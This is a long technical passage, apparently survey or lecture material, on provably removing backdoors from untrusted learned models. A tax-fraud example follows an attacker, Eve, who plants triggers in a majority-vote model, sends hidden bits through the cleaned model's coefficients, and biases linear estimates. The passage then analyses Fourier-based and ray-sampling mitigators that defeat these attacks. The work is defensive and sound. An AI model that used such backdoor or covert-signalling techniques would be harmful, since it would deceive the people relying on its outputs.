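Differential privacy, a standard way of protecting people whose records are in a database, uses the same kind of argument. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes it as a promise to each person that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use your data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, usually written e^ε. You needn't worry about contributing your record, because the results would be nearly the same without it. Likewise, the IRS needn't worry about what Eve put in her model, because the cleaned model would be nearly the same if she had put in something else.

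The comparison is limited because differential privacy only restricts how much changing one record can affect the results, which may still depend heavily on the database as a whole. A mitigator has to restrict the effect of replacing the entire suspect model with any other model whose loss is low enough.

The definitions also measure closeness differently. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rank the protection from differential privacy below their total variation security and above cutoff security. This ranking is right for common events. With ε = 0.1, differential privacy allows the probability of an outcome to move from about 47.5% to 52.5%, which total variation security rules out once μ(s) is small. The order can reverse for extremely rare events. Differential privacy limits the change in probability to a fixed factor, so a one-in-a-trillion event stays close to one in a trillion, while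 a total variation distance of one in a million would let it become a million times more likely.

The order of quantifiers matters in this field too. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) compares many definitions of a stable learning algorithm, in which the distribution of the algorithm's output has to stay close to some reference distribution. Some definitions allow a different reference for each population, while others require a single reference for all of them. The paper shows that the same classes of functions are learnable under the strict form of differential privacy as under the single-reference definitions, and under a looser form as under the others. Backdoor mitigation has to let the canonical distribution vary with D. Otherwise the IRS would get nearly the same model whether large cash deposits indicated fraud or honesty, and that model couldn't be accurate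 in both cases.

### What the defender checks, assumes and pays

The guarantee depends on Eve's model having loss at most ε₀ and on D belonging to F. The IRS can check the loss by measuring the model's error rate on labeled samples. With m samples, the standard error is at most 1/(2√m), so reducing it to about ε₀ takes on the order of 1/ε₀² samples.

The measurement is never exact, so a careful buyer leaves a margin. Suppose ε₀ is 1% and the IRS has 10,000 audited returns that Eve has never seen. A model with a true loss of 1% makes about 100 errors on them, give or take 10. If the IRS accepts only models that make at most 60 errors, a model with a loss above 1% passes less than once in 20,000 tries, while a model with a loss of 0.4% nearly always passes.

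Membership in F is harder to establish. A few labeled samples may be enough to test it for some families, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues mention an existing method for nearly linear data that works under further assumptions. They also suggest that, for some global mitigators, it might be possible to prove that an accurate output implies a suitable D. Otherwise, the defender has to assume membership.

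The two conditions also differ in how easily the IRS can tell that they have failed. If Eve's model is too inaccurate, the IRS finds out before relying on it. But the IRS may not notice if the ground truth lacks the assumed structure, because a cleaned model can have low loss on random returns and still contain some of Eve's choices.

Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition perfectly, because its output doesn't depend on f, so the distribution of that output can serve as the canonical distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore separately require mitigation to be much more efficient than retraining.

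In *Lecture 17*, the written notes of Vafa's MIT lecture, Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) make this requirement part of the definition. They replace the canonical distribution with a simulator, a procedure that has access to D but never to the suspect model. At every input, the mitigator's answer has to be statistically close to the simulator's. If someone who never saw Eve's model could have produced nearly the same answers, the answers can't reveal anything she put there. Cryptographers often use this kind of argument. Running the simulator instead may be impractical for the IRS, because it may need as many labeled samples as retraining, or far more computing time than the IRS has.

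A mitigator can learn from Eve's model without being influenced by her choices if it extracts only what all sufficiently accurate models have in common. For example, when the task is to compute 7x modulo 100, the self-corrector recovers the same function from any program that is wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which errors Eve chose.

### When the canonical answer is wrong

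One objection is that a taxpayer cares about being judged correctly, which the definition doesn't guarantee because its accuracy condition is again an average. If canonical models have a loss of 10%, they are wrong about one return in ten, and x* may be one of those.

A rival definition, discussed again below, does require the mitigator to recover the true function's answer. This is often impossible under the assumptions here. If the true function follows a linear rule everywhere except at one return, only an audit of that return can reveal the exception. But if the true function follows the rule exactly, it can itself serve as the canonical model, and every input then gets the right answer up to the mitigator's tolerance.

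Eve did not choose the canonical model's errors. Suppose all 1,000 people on her whitelist cheat, and canonical models miss 10% of frauds like theirs. Her original model lets all 1,000 through. After mitigation with total variation security, about 900 of them would be audited, as they would if Eve had never made a list.

Eve may still be able to exploit errors that she didn't plant. The canonical model depends only on the ground truth and the mitigator, so someone who knows enough about both could work out which frauds it tends to miss and recruit the taxpayers who commit them as customers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also allow that a model may have adversarial examples, inputs that it misjudges after a small change, besides those an attacker planted. The definition doesn't rule these out in canonical models. But Eve's key doesn't help her find them, and an outsider who knew as much about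 taxpayers would have the same chance.

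## Rebuilding a clean model from its Fourier coefficients

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve total variation security with a global mitigator for certain yes-or-no tasks whose inputs are strings of n bits. Their mitigator uses Fourier analysis to write the suspect model as a sum of simple components, lists the large ones, and measures their sizes again on trusted labels.

### Functions as sums of parities

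Let each bit be +1 or −1, and let the label be +1 (honest, say) or −1 (fraudulent). For a subset S of the n bits, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. This product is a parity: it is −1 if an odd number of the bits in S are −1, and +1 otherwise. For the empty subset it is always 1. As O'Donnell (2021) shows in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every function f on n bits is a weighted sum of these parities in exactly one way:

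f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x), with one term for each of the 2^n subsets S.

The Fourier coefficient of f on S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs. If f only takes the values ±1, f̂(S) is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity χ_S minus the share on which it disagrees.

Take the majority of three bits, which is +1 if at least two of them are +1. It agrees with the first bit on three quarters of inputs, so its coefficient on {1} is ¾ − ¼ = ½. The full expansion is

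maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the input (1, 1, −1), this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should.

By Parseval's identity, the average of f(x)² over all inputs equals the sum of all the f̂(S)². For a function with values ±1, both sides are 1. (Majority has four nonzero coefficients whose squares are each ¼.) Such a function therefore has at most 1/τ² coefficients of size τ or more. The identity also applies to the difference between two functions f and h, so their mean squared difference equals the sum of all the (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))². If two functions are close on average, every coefficient of one is therefore close to the same coefficient of the other.

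A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Majority is ½-heavy. Any function with values ±1 that depends on only k of its bits is 2^(1−k)-heavy, because each coefficient is an average of 2^k numbers that are all ±1. Their sum is even, so the coefficient is a multiple of 2^(1−k). O'Donnell extends this to all ±1-valued functions of degree k, where the degree is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient. This class includes every decision tree that reads at most k bits of any input.

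### Finding the large coefficients

The defender can easily estimate one coefficient by querying f at random inputs x and averaging f(x)·χ_S(x). With 10,000 queries, the error is about 0.01. But there are 2^n coefficients, which is more than 10^308 when n = 1,024.

Goldreich and Levin solved this problem in 1989, for use in cryptography. Their algorithm finds every coefficient of at least some size θ without going through the subsets one by one. In O'Donnell's version, it works as follows:

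1. Put all 2^n subsets into one group.
2. Split a group in two, according to whether a subset contains the next bit.
3. Estimate the weight of each half, which is the sum of its squared coefficients.
4. Drop a half if its estimated weight is at most θ²/2.
5. Continue until every remaining group contains a single subset.

The third step has to find the weight of a group without examining its members individually. When the splitting has reached bit k, a group consists of all subsets that combine a fixed set A of the first k bits with any selection of the last n − k. The defender draws random values z for the last n − k bits and two independent sets of random values, u and v, for the first k. The defender then queries f at (u, z) and (v, z) and multiplies the two answers by each other and by χ_A(u) and χ_A(v). The average of this product over many draws estimates the weight of the group.

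To see why, we can hold z fixed, so that f is a function of the first k bits alone. Its coefficient on A is then the sum of f̂(A ∪ T)·χ_T(z) over all subsets T of the remaining bits. Since u and v are independent, the average of the product for this z is the square of that coefficient. By Parseval's identity, averaging over z as well gives the sum of f̂(A ∪ T)² over all T, which is the group's weight. Each query on its own is a uniformly random input, as in the self-correctors for linear functions, so Eve cannot steer the defender toward inputs she has corrupted.

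If every estimate is accurate to within θ²/4, the search never drops a coefficient of size θ or more and never keeps one smaller than θ/2. Every surviving group has weight at least θ²/4 and the total weight is at most 1, so there are never more than 4/θ² groups, and the search makes at most 4n/θ² splits. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states the algorithm for any function whose values have size at most 1, with a number of queries that grows as n log n in the number of bits, multiplied by a polynomial in 1/θ.

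One example is the majority of bits 1 to 3 as a function of 13 bits, ten of which have no effect. Splitting its Fourier coefficients on bit 1 gives two groups of weight ½, and splitting those on bit 2 gives four of weight ¼. Each split on one of the remaining 11 bits gives four groups of weight ¼ and four of weight 0, and the search drops the latter. It makes 94 weight estimates in total, far fewer than the 8,192 coefficients.

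Kushilevitz and Mansour used this search in a learning algorithm that finds the large coefficients, estimates each one, adds up the corresponding terms and predicts the sign of the sum. It learns decision trees in time polynomial in the number of bits and the size of the tree. Bshouty and Feldman (2002) point out in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* that the algorithm requires query access, which learners often lack. The IRS has query access to Eve's model, but it can't trust the answers.

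### What the mitigator takes from the suspect model

The mitigator gets around this by using Eve's answers only to find out which coefficients are large. It takes three steps:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model f. The search returns a list that includes every subset with a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 and none with a coefficient below τ/2.
2. For each subset S on the list, average y·χ_S(x) over m trusted labeled samples (x, y).
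3. Output the function g that has these averages as its coefficients and zeros everywhere else.

The 2024 paper proves in Theorem 6.3 that rebuilding the model from its Fourier coefficients is secure in total variation distance. The theorem assumes that all 2^n inputs are equally likely and that labels and model outputs lie between −1 and 1. It also assumes that the suspect model and some τ-heavy function h each have a square loss of at most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)².

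The proof first shows that Eve has no influence over the list. The distance between two functions here is the square root of their mean squared difference. Both f and h are within √ε₀ of the labels, so they are within 2√ε₀ of each other, which is at most τ/3. By Parseval's identity, each coefficient of f is therefore within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. If h has a nonzero coefficient on S, its absolute value is at least τ, so that of f's coefficient is at least 2τ/3 and S goes on the list. If h's coefficient is zero, f's is at most τ/3 in absolute value and S stays off. Unless the search fails, which has negligible probability, the list contains exactly the subsets where h has a nonzero coefficient, for every model Eve could have supplied.

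The second step doesn't use f. It averages y·χ_S(x) over the samples, and the expected value of this average is the true coefficient of the average label. The samples and the list therefore determine the output g. If the defender ran the same procedure on h instead of f, the list would almost always be the same, and g would then have the same distribution. The output distribution for h can serve as the canonical one, and its distance from the output distribution for f is at most the probability that one of the searches fails.

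It remains to show that g is accurate. The number of samples m is on the order of

(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)),

where ε₁ is the loss the defender will accept and may be any number above ε₀. With this many samples, the squared error of each estimated coefficient is at most τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)/4. The list has at most 4/τ² entries, so together these errors add at most ε₁ − ε₀ to the loss. Off the list, g and h both have coefficients of zero and make the same errors. The loss of g is therefore at most that of h plus ε₁ − ε₀, which is no more than ε₁.

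*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) uses a similar division of labor, in which a verifier with limited resources gets help from a prover it doesn't trust. The prover runs the Goldreich–Levin search and sends the list of subsets, and the verifier estimates their coefficients with its own random queries. A dishonest prover could leave subsets out, so the verifier first works out how large the heavy coefficients are, without learning which subsets they belong to. The IRS doesn't need this check, because no large coefficient can be hidden if the model's loss is low enough.

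### A backdoor in a majority vote

Suppose the true label is the majority of bits 1 to 3, and Eve's model outputs that label unless bits 4 to 13 all equal 1, in which case it outputs the opposite. The model is wrong on one input in 1,024, but anyone who knows the trigger can make it misclassify any input by setting those ten bits to 1, even though they should have no effect.

The product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over the ten trigger bits is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it is 1/1,024 times the sum of all 1,024 parities on those bits. Eve's model is the majority function multiplied by 1 minus twice this product, and its coefficients are as follows:

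| Subsets | How many | Coefficient in majority | Coefficient in Eve's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 1/2 | 511/1,024 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | −1/2 | −511/1,024 |
| One of these four plus at least one trigger bit | 4,092 | 0 | ±1/1,024 |
| All others | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |

The backdoor completely changes the model's answers on a few inputs, but it changes each of 4,096 coefficients only very slightly. Here τ is ½, so the search may drop any coefficient below ¼. The 4,092 new coefficients have a combined weight of about 0.004, while a single coefficient of ¼ has a weight of 0.0625. The search therefore drops any group without one of the four original subsets the first time it weighs that group, and the final list is {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}.

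The defender then needs about 510 trusted labels to estimate all four coefficients to within ¼, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Suppose the estimates are 0.46, 0.53, 0.49 and −0.52. For an input that starts with (1, 1, −1) and contains the trigger, Eve's model outputs −1. The new model computes 0.46 + 0.53 − 0.49 + 0.52 = 1.02, and its sign gives the correct answer, +1. If all four estimates are within ¼ of the true values, the total error is less than 1, so the sign is right on every input.

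Estimating the coefficients from trusted labels prevents Eve from using them to send a message. Eve's model could be used for this step too, and querying it is easier than getting trusted labels, but the estimates would then center on 511/1,024 instead of ½. If they used enough queries, an accomplice who saw the cleaned model's coefficients could notice the difference and read Eve's message from it.

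Eve could also try to add her own subset to the list. Each answer she changes moves the product f(x)·χ_S(x) by 2, so changing a fraction p of the answers moves a coefficient by at most 2p. To raise a coefficient from zero to ¼, she would have to give wrong answers on at least an eighth of all inputs, and the IRS would notice this when it measured the model's loss.

### Where the argument breaks down

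If Eve's model may have a square loss as high as τ², she can remove a true coefficient entirely. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show this with a function that has two coefficients of size τ. For example, let the true label be a score of ½x₁ + ½x₂, so that τ = ½. Eve can deliver either ½x₁ or ½x₂, and either would pass the test because its square loss is exactly ¼, or τ². The search finds only {1} in the first model and only {2} in the second, so Eve can send one bit of information through the mitigator by choosing which of the two input bits the cleaned model ignores.

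They conclude that going beyond τ² would require new ideas. Part of the gap between (τ/6)² and τ² exists because the algorithm accepts the list without checking it. A defender could also search Eve's model for smaller coefficients, then remove every subset whose coefficient in the trusted labels is below τ/2. By the same distance argument, this would work for any ε₀ below τ²/4, although the search would take more computation near that limit.

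### Compared with learning from scratch

A defender who ignores Eve's model has only labeled samples. The standard method for that situation is Linial, Mansour and Nisan's low-degree algorithm, from *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (1993). Without searching, it estimates the coefficient of every subset of up to k bits from the same random samples, then adds up the terms and predicts the sign of the sum. They developed it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, after proving that such circuits have nearly all of their Fourier weight on small subsets. Like the mitigator, the algorithm requires uniformly random inputs.

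Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the two approaches for ±1-valued functions of degree log₂ n. The low-degree algorithm checks roughly n^(log n) subsets, a quasi-polynomial number that grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, because these functions are 2/n-heavy and so have at most n²/4 nonzero coefficients.

For n = 1,024, the degree is 10, and there are about 3 × 10^23 subsets of up to ten bits. A computer that processed a billion subsets per second would need about ten million years to go through them all, whereas the mitigator's list has at most 262,144 entries.

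The mitigator's short list reduces computing time almost exclusively. All the true coefficients are multiples of 1/512, so an estimate that is off by less than 1/1,024 can be rounded to the exact value. O'Donnell uses this trick to learn such functions without error. If the labels have no noise and the defender accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure, about 144 million samples are enough to do this for all 3 × 10^23 subsets at once. With the short list, about 57 million are enough, which is a modest saving for a buyer whose main expense is audits.

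The textbook search runs in polynomial time but is still impractical at this size. The number of queries needed to weigh one group grows as 1/θ⁴. With θ = 2τ/3 = 1/768, this is about 350 billion before any constant factors, and the search has to weigh many groups. The comparison only shows how the two running times grow with n.

The mitigator's advantage also requires that there be no much faster way to learn from samples. The usual test case is the k-junta, a function that depends on only k of the n bits, where the learner doesn't know which. According to the November 2025 survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the main obstacle is identifying those k bits faster than by trying all combinations. The low-degree algorithm is no faster in general, because a junta can be the parity of its k bits. Its only nonzero coefficient is then on the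 full set of k, so the coefficients on smaller subsets don't help identify the bits. The survey lists an algorithm by Gregory Valiant as the fastest known, with a running time of about n^(0.6k). When k is log₂ n, this is still quasi-polynomial, and for n = 1,024 it comes to about 10^18 steps. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this case.

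A related problem is learning parity with noise. If every label is the exact parity of some unknown subset, a learner can find the subset by solving a system of linear equations. If a random share η of the labels is wrong, the equations contradict each other, and cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can recover the subset from random samples. With query access to a function close to the parity, the Goldreich–Levin search finds the subset efficiently. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) studies a relative of junta learning, in which the learner reconstructs a probability distribution over bit strings that is uniform except for a pattern in k of the bits. The paper proves that any algorithm for this task could be used to learn noisy parities of k bits, with an overhead polynomial in 2^k and 1/(1 − 2η). For k = log₂ n, this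 overhead is polynomial in n.

Both hardness claims are conjectures. A fast algorithm for either problem would reduce the computation needed for retraining, which would give the IRS less reason to buy Eve's model. It would not make the mitigator less secure, because the proof of Theorem 6.3 does not rely on any computational hardness assumption.

### The price in accuracy

Corollary 6.5 adapts the theorem to yes-or-no labels and the 0-1 loss. With labels of +1 and −1, a wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so a model that is wrong on a share ε₀ of inputs has a square loss of 4ε₀. The condition on the suspect model becomes ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)². The mitigator outputs the sign of g, and its guaranteed loss ε₁ can be any number above 4ε₀. The cleaned model may therefore be wrong about four times as often as the suspect one, though in the majority example it makes no errors.

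This condition is very strict for functions of degree log₂ n. With n = 1,024 and τ = 1/512, the suspect model may be wrong on at most one input in 37,748,736. To be 95% sure that Eve's model meets this limit, the IRS would have to test it on about 113 million labeled inputs without finding an error. Eve's model could still meet the limit with a backdoor whose trigger requires 26 particular bits to have particular values, because that trigger affects only about one input in 67 million. The mitigator would remove this backdoor.

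However, the method can tolerate far more errors than the corollary allows. Suppose f and h both take only the values ±1 and each disagrees with the labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs. They then disagree with each other on at most a fraction 2ε₀. Changing a fraction p of answers moves a coefficient by at most 2p, so no coefficient differs by more than 4ε₀. This is at most τ/3 whenever ε₀ ≤ τ/12, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For τ = 1/512, the limit would be one wrong input in 6,144, which the IRS could check with about 18,000 labels. The corollary's limit is the square of this one because its proof first converts to square loss and then uses Parseval's identity, which gives a weaker bound when errors are rare but large.

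The tax model fails even the looser condition. Apart from a single parity, no function with values ±1 can be more than ½-heavy, because at most one of its coefficients can exceed ½. So in the best realistic case, the corollary allows an error rate of 1/576, or about 0.17%, and the looser condition allows 1/24, or about 4.2%. Eve's model is wrong on 10% of filings. The true labels must also be this close to a heavy function, so noise in the audits counts against the same limit. The theorem also requires the input bits to be independent coin flips, which the bits of a tax return are not, so the guarantee would not apply even if Eve's model were more accurate.

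## Correcting one prediction when the truth is nearly linear

The Fourier mitigator outputs a whole clean model, but it only works on strings of bits. Many models take real numbers and return a number, such as an estimate of the tax someone owes. Goldwasser and colleagues give local mitigators for these models in their 2024 paper. The simplest corrects the estimate for a single input x* and uses no labeled samples.

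The inputs are points with n coordinates, spread uniformly over a known convex region inside the unit ball (the set of points at distance at most 1 from the origin). A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The true labels have to lie close to an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant:

h(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

### Why the method for finite groups fails

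On a finite group, a self-corrector computes a linear function at x* from two queries, each uniformly random. The obvious way to copy this, ignoring the constant b, is to draw u uniformly from the region and compute f(u) + f(x* − u).

The query at u is uniform over the region, but the query at x* − u can fall outside it. Modulo 100, x* − u is also uniform because the numbers wrap around, which real numbers don't do. If the region is the interval from −1 to 1 and x* is 0.9, then x* − u is uniform between −0.1 and 1.9, so 45% of the draws fall outside the region. In many dimensions, nearly all of them do. For the unit ball with n = 100 and x* at distance 0.9 from the center, x* − u lands inside the ball about once in 500,000 draws.

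Even a query that stays inside the region follows the wrong distribution, so an attacker targeting x* can predict where the query is likely to fall and corrupt f there.

*On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) describes the same obstacle in testing whether a function is linear. Self-correction there also depends on every query having the same distribution on its own. There is no uniform distribution over all of real space, as *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) points out, so these testers draw their points from a normal distribution.

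Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, avoid this obstacle by scaling down the point p where they want the value. They divide p by a whole number k large enough to bring it within 1/50 of the origin. For a normally distributed x, p/k − x then has almost the same distribution as x, with a total variation distance of at most 0.01. They take the most common value of f(p/k − x) + f(x) and multiply it by k. In 100 dimensions, a typical p has length 10, so k is 500. Multiplying by k adds no error in their setting, where the answers are exact. But if a model's two answers were each off by a cent, the result could be off by 500 times two cents, or $10.

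### Two uniform points on one ray

Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each is uniform over the region. Their correlated sampling lemma says how to do this:

1. Draw x uniformly from the region.
2. Follow the ray from x* through x until it reaches the boundary, and call its length t.
3. Draw a distance r′ between 0 and t, with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ at distance r.
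4. Let x′ be the point on the ray at distance r′ from x*.

By the lemma, x′ has exactly the same distribution as x, whatever x* is. Step 3 is easy because t·p^(1/n) has the right density when p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The lemma follows from describing each point by its direction from x* and its distance r. The points in nearly the same direction form a narrow cone with its tip at x*, and the cone's cross-section at distance r has a size proportional to r^(n−1). So if a uniformly random point lies in a given direction, its distance has a density proportional to r^(n−1), up to the boundary. Convexity ensures that the ray has no gaps between x* and the boundary. Step 3 keeps the direction of x and redraws its distance from this same density, so the new point has the same distribution as x.

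Drawing x′ uniformly from the ray would sample points near x* too often. Suppose the region is the unit ball, n is 100 and x* is the center. The ball of radius ½ around the center contains only 2^−100 of the volume, or less than one part in 10^30, so Eve could corrupt every input in it without measurably affecting her model's loss. A uniform draw from the ray would land in that ball, and so hit a corrupted input, half the time.

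The mistake is an instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. A random point has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line, so the distribution on the line depends on which thin shape approximates the line. A strip of constant width gives a uniform distribution, and a cone gives a density proportional to r^(n−1). The cone is right here because the procedure selects the ray by its direction from x*.

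The two points are correlated because they share a ray, but Vafa notes that they are independent once the ray is fixed, which is convenient for the calculations below.

The lemma needs a region without holes, so it doesn't apply when every input is a string of zeros and ones. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct linear functions on such strings, including real-valued ones. The number of queries grows roughly as log n, which an earlier lower bound shows is nearly optimal. On a convex region, each round takes two queries for any n.

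### Extrapolating back to x*

Along the ray, h is a straight-line function of the distance from x*. It has the form αr + β, and β is h(x*), the value the defender wants. Two points determine a line, so if f is accurate at x and x′, the defender can extend the line back to r = 0. The basic mitigator, Algorithm 2 in the 2024 paper, does this for 320s pairs of points, where s is the security parameter. For each pair, it

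1. draws x and x′ using the lemma, and records their distances r and r′ from x*,
2. computes the multiplier λ = r/(r − r′),
3. discards the pair if λ is larger than 4n in absolute value, and
4. otherwise queries f at both points and computes the estimate g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′).

The output is the median of all the estimates. The weights 1 − λ and λ sum to 1, so they preserve the constant term in h. They also cancel the slope terms in r and r′, because (1 − λ)r + λr′ = 0.

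Theorem 7.1 applies when the model and some affine function h are each within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. Then, for every x*, the corrected output is within δ of h(x*), except with probability negligible in s. This is cutoff loss security with h as the canonical model. The procedure makes at most 640s queries, regardless of n.

The proof must show that enough pairs survive the filter. Each distance is t·p^(1/n), where p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability 1/8, one of the pair's two values of p is below 1/4 and the other is above 3/4. The distances then differ by at least t·((3/4)^(1/n) − (1/4)^(1/n)), which keeps the multiplier below 4n. So at least one pair in eight survives on average.

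Most of the surviving pairs must also be good, meaning that the model is within δ/(10n) of h at both points. The model and h are each within δ/(20n) of the label on 99% of inputs, so they are within δ/(10n) of each other on at least 98%. Each point of a pair is uniformly distributed, so at most 4% of pairs are bad. In the worst case, all the bad pairs survive the filter while only one pair in eight survives overall, so at most 8 × 4% = 32% of the surviving pairs are bad.

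For a good pair, the error in g is at most (|1 − λ| + |λ|) times δ/(10n). Since |1 − λ| + |λ| is at most 9n, the error is at most 0.9δ. More than two thirds of the surviving estimates are therefore expected to be within 0.9δ of h(x*). The median is also that close if more than half of them are, which fails with probability at most 4e^−s.

### A model with 100 inputs

Suppose n is 100, s is 20, and the labels are taxes in thousands of dollars. The defender wants an answer accurate to within 0.1, or $100. The theorem then requires Eve's model to be accurate to within 0.1/2,000 = 0.00005, or five cents, on 99% of inputs. The true labels must also lie within five cents of an affine function on 99% of inputs.

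The requirement is this strict because almost all of the ray's probability is near its far end. If the ray has length 1, a quarter of the draws are below 0.986, and another quarter are above 0.997. Suppose the defender has one point at each of these distances. The points are about 0.011 apart, and the defender has to extend the line through them back by 0.986, about 90 times the gap between them. The resulting estimate gives the model's two answers weights of about 91.5 and −90.5. If the model is five cents too high at one point and five cents too low at the other, the estimate is off by 182 × 5 cents, or $9.10.

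The mitigator draws 6,400 pairs, so it makes at most 12,800 queries. The probability that its answer is off by more than $100 is less than one in 100 million.

The method performs better than the proof guarantees. For n = 100, about 78% of pairs survive the filter instead of one in eight, and most of them have multipliers far below the limit of 400. Discarded pairs need no queries, so the total is about 10,000 queries. Repeating the error calculation with these proportions gives a margin of roughly $30 instead of $100, but the margin still grows with n in the same way.

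On some regions, any method that only queries the model must lose precision in proportion to n. Suppose the region is a cone with x* at its tip. The true function could be 0 everywhere, or it could fall linearly from 1 at the tip to 0 at the base. With n = 100, 99% of the cone's volume lies within 4.5% of its height from the base, so the two functions differ by at most 0.045 on 99% of inputs. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.045 on those inputs in both cases, and querying it can't determine whether the correct value at the tip is 0 or 1. As n grows, the 0.045 shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

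On a ball, a version of Fleming and Yoshida's shrinking trick would amplify the error less than the ray method does. The defender could draw u uniformly from the ball, subtract f(u) from f(u + x*/40), and multiply the difference by 40. With n = 100, the shifted point stays inside the ball at least 90% of the time, and the defender can discard the rounds in which it doesn't. Averaging f(w) and f(−w) for another random w gives the constant term. Taking the median over many rounds would multiply the permitted error by about 160 instead of 2,000, and the smaller factor grows only as √n. The ray method, however, works for every convex region, including the cone.

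Other algorithms also need few queries but require very precise answers. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that tests whether a function is linear and depends on at most k of its n inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, but the error allowed in each answer shrinks as 1/(nk)².

### What the attacker still controls

Goldwasser and colleagues trace Eve's control over where the answer falls inside the error band to errors that change steadily with distance from x*.

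Suppose the true labels follow h exactly and Eve wants to raise the estimate for one particular taxpayer, x*. With n = 100, 99% of inputs are at least 95.5% of the way from x* to the boundary. Eve makes her model five cents too high at the 95.5% point and five cents too low at the boundary, with the error changing linearly in between. The model is still accurate to five cents on 99% of inputs, but extending the error line back to x* gives an error of $2.17. Every pair of points therefore gives an estimate that is $2.17 too high, and so does the median, however many pairs the defender draws.

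Eve can make the estimate $2.17 too low by reversing the signs, or choose any smaller error in either direction by using a gentler slope. This simple attack shifts the estimate by far less than the $100 that the theorem allows. Even so, she could sell a reliable discount, which would grow with n if the accuracy requirement stayed at five cents.

### Measuring the bias with trusted labels

The improved mitigator, Algorithm 4, removes this bias using labeled samples. It requires a stronger assumption about the labels, which Goldwasser and colleagues call benign noise. Each label must equal h(x) plus a random error that is independent of x, symmetric about zero, and subgaussian, meaning large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The basic mitigator allows 1% of the true labels to be arbitrary, but the improved one doesn't. The noise must also be small. With δ = $100 and n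 = 100, its standard deviation can be at most about 41 cents, even at the largest error rate the theorem permits. Eve's model can still be wrong in any way on inputs where its accuracy isn't guaranteed.

For each labeled sample (x, y), the mitigator draws x′ on the ray as before, and keeps the pair if both weights are at most 4n in absolute value. It then computes two numbers:

- g = (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x′), an estimate of h(x*) that uses the trusted label at x and the model's answer at x′.
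- b = (1 − λ)·(f(x) − y), the model's measured error at x, multiplied by the weight that the basic mitigator would have given it.

Apart from noise, the error in g is λ times the model's error at x′. The defender can't measure the model's error there directly because x′ has no label. But x and x′ have the same distribution, and swapping them turns λ into 1 − λ. So b has the same distribution as the model's contribution to the error in g, measured against the label x′ would have had. In the straight-line attack, Eve's errors raise g by $1.09 on average, which is also the average of b. This is half of the $2.17 because only one of the two values now comes from her model.

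The mitigator then subtracts one sample's b from a different sample's g. Both the noise and the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution are symmetric about zero, so g − b is symmetric about h(x*). Eve can still affect the spread of these values, but not their center.

Using different samples for g and b guarantees that they are independent. Without independence, two numbers can have the same distribution but a difference that isn't symmetric. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a pair that is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Each number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but the first minus the second is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise.

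### Averaging medians

The defender now has values that are symmetric about the right answer, but some may be enormous because Eve's model can return any number on a small share of inputs. This makes a plain average unsafe. A single median is safe from huge values but may never converge to the center. If half of the values are −1 and half are 1, the center is 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always −1 or 1.

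The standard robust method is the median of means, which splits the values into batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. Goldwasser and colleagues show how it fails when bad values are common. In their example, two thirds of the time a value comes from an honest source, which gives −1 or 1 with equal probability. The other third of the time, the value is a huge number c. The aim is to recover the honest source's average, which is 0.

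In batches of ten, 98% of the batches contain at least one c. If c is a million, each of those batches averages at least 99,999, so the median of the averages is at least that large. Batches of two have the same problem, because five in nine still contain a c. With one value per batch, the method is an ordinary median, which gives 1.

They therefore reverse the order with a mean-of-medians estimator, which splits m values into about √m batches of √m values each, takes the median of each batch, and averages the medians. A batch median can be huge only if at least half of the batch is bad, which is very unlikely in a large batch when at least two thirds of the values are good.

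This method doesn't recover 0 in the example above either. Because the bad values all lie on one side of 0, nearly every batch median is 1, and their average is close to 1. Theorem 8.1, which covers the estimator, also requires the whole distribution, including the bad values, to be symmetric about the right answer. The bias subtraction provides this symmetry. If the bad values in the example were c and −c equally often, the batch medians would be −1 and 1 equally often, and their average would approach 0.

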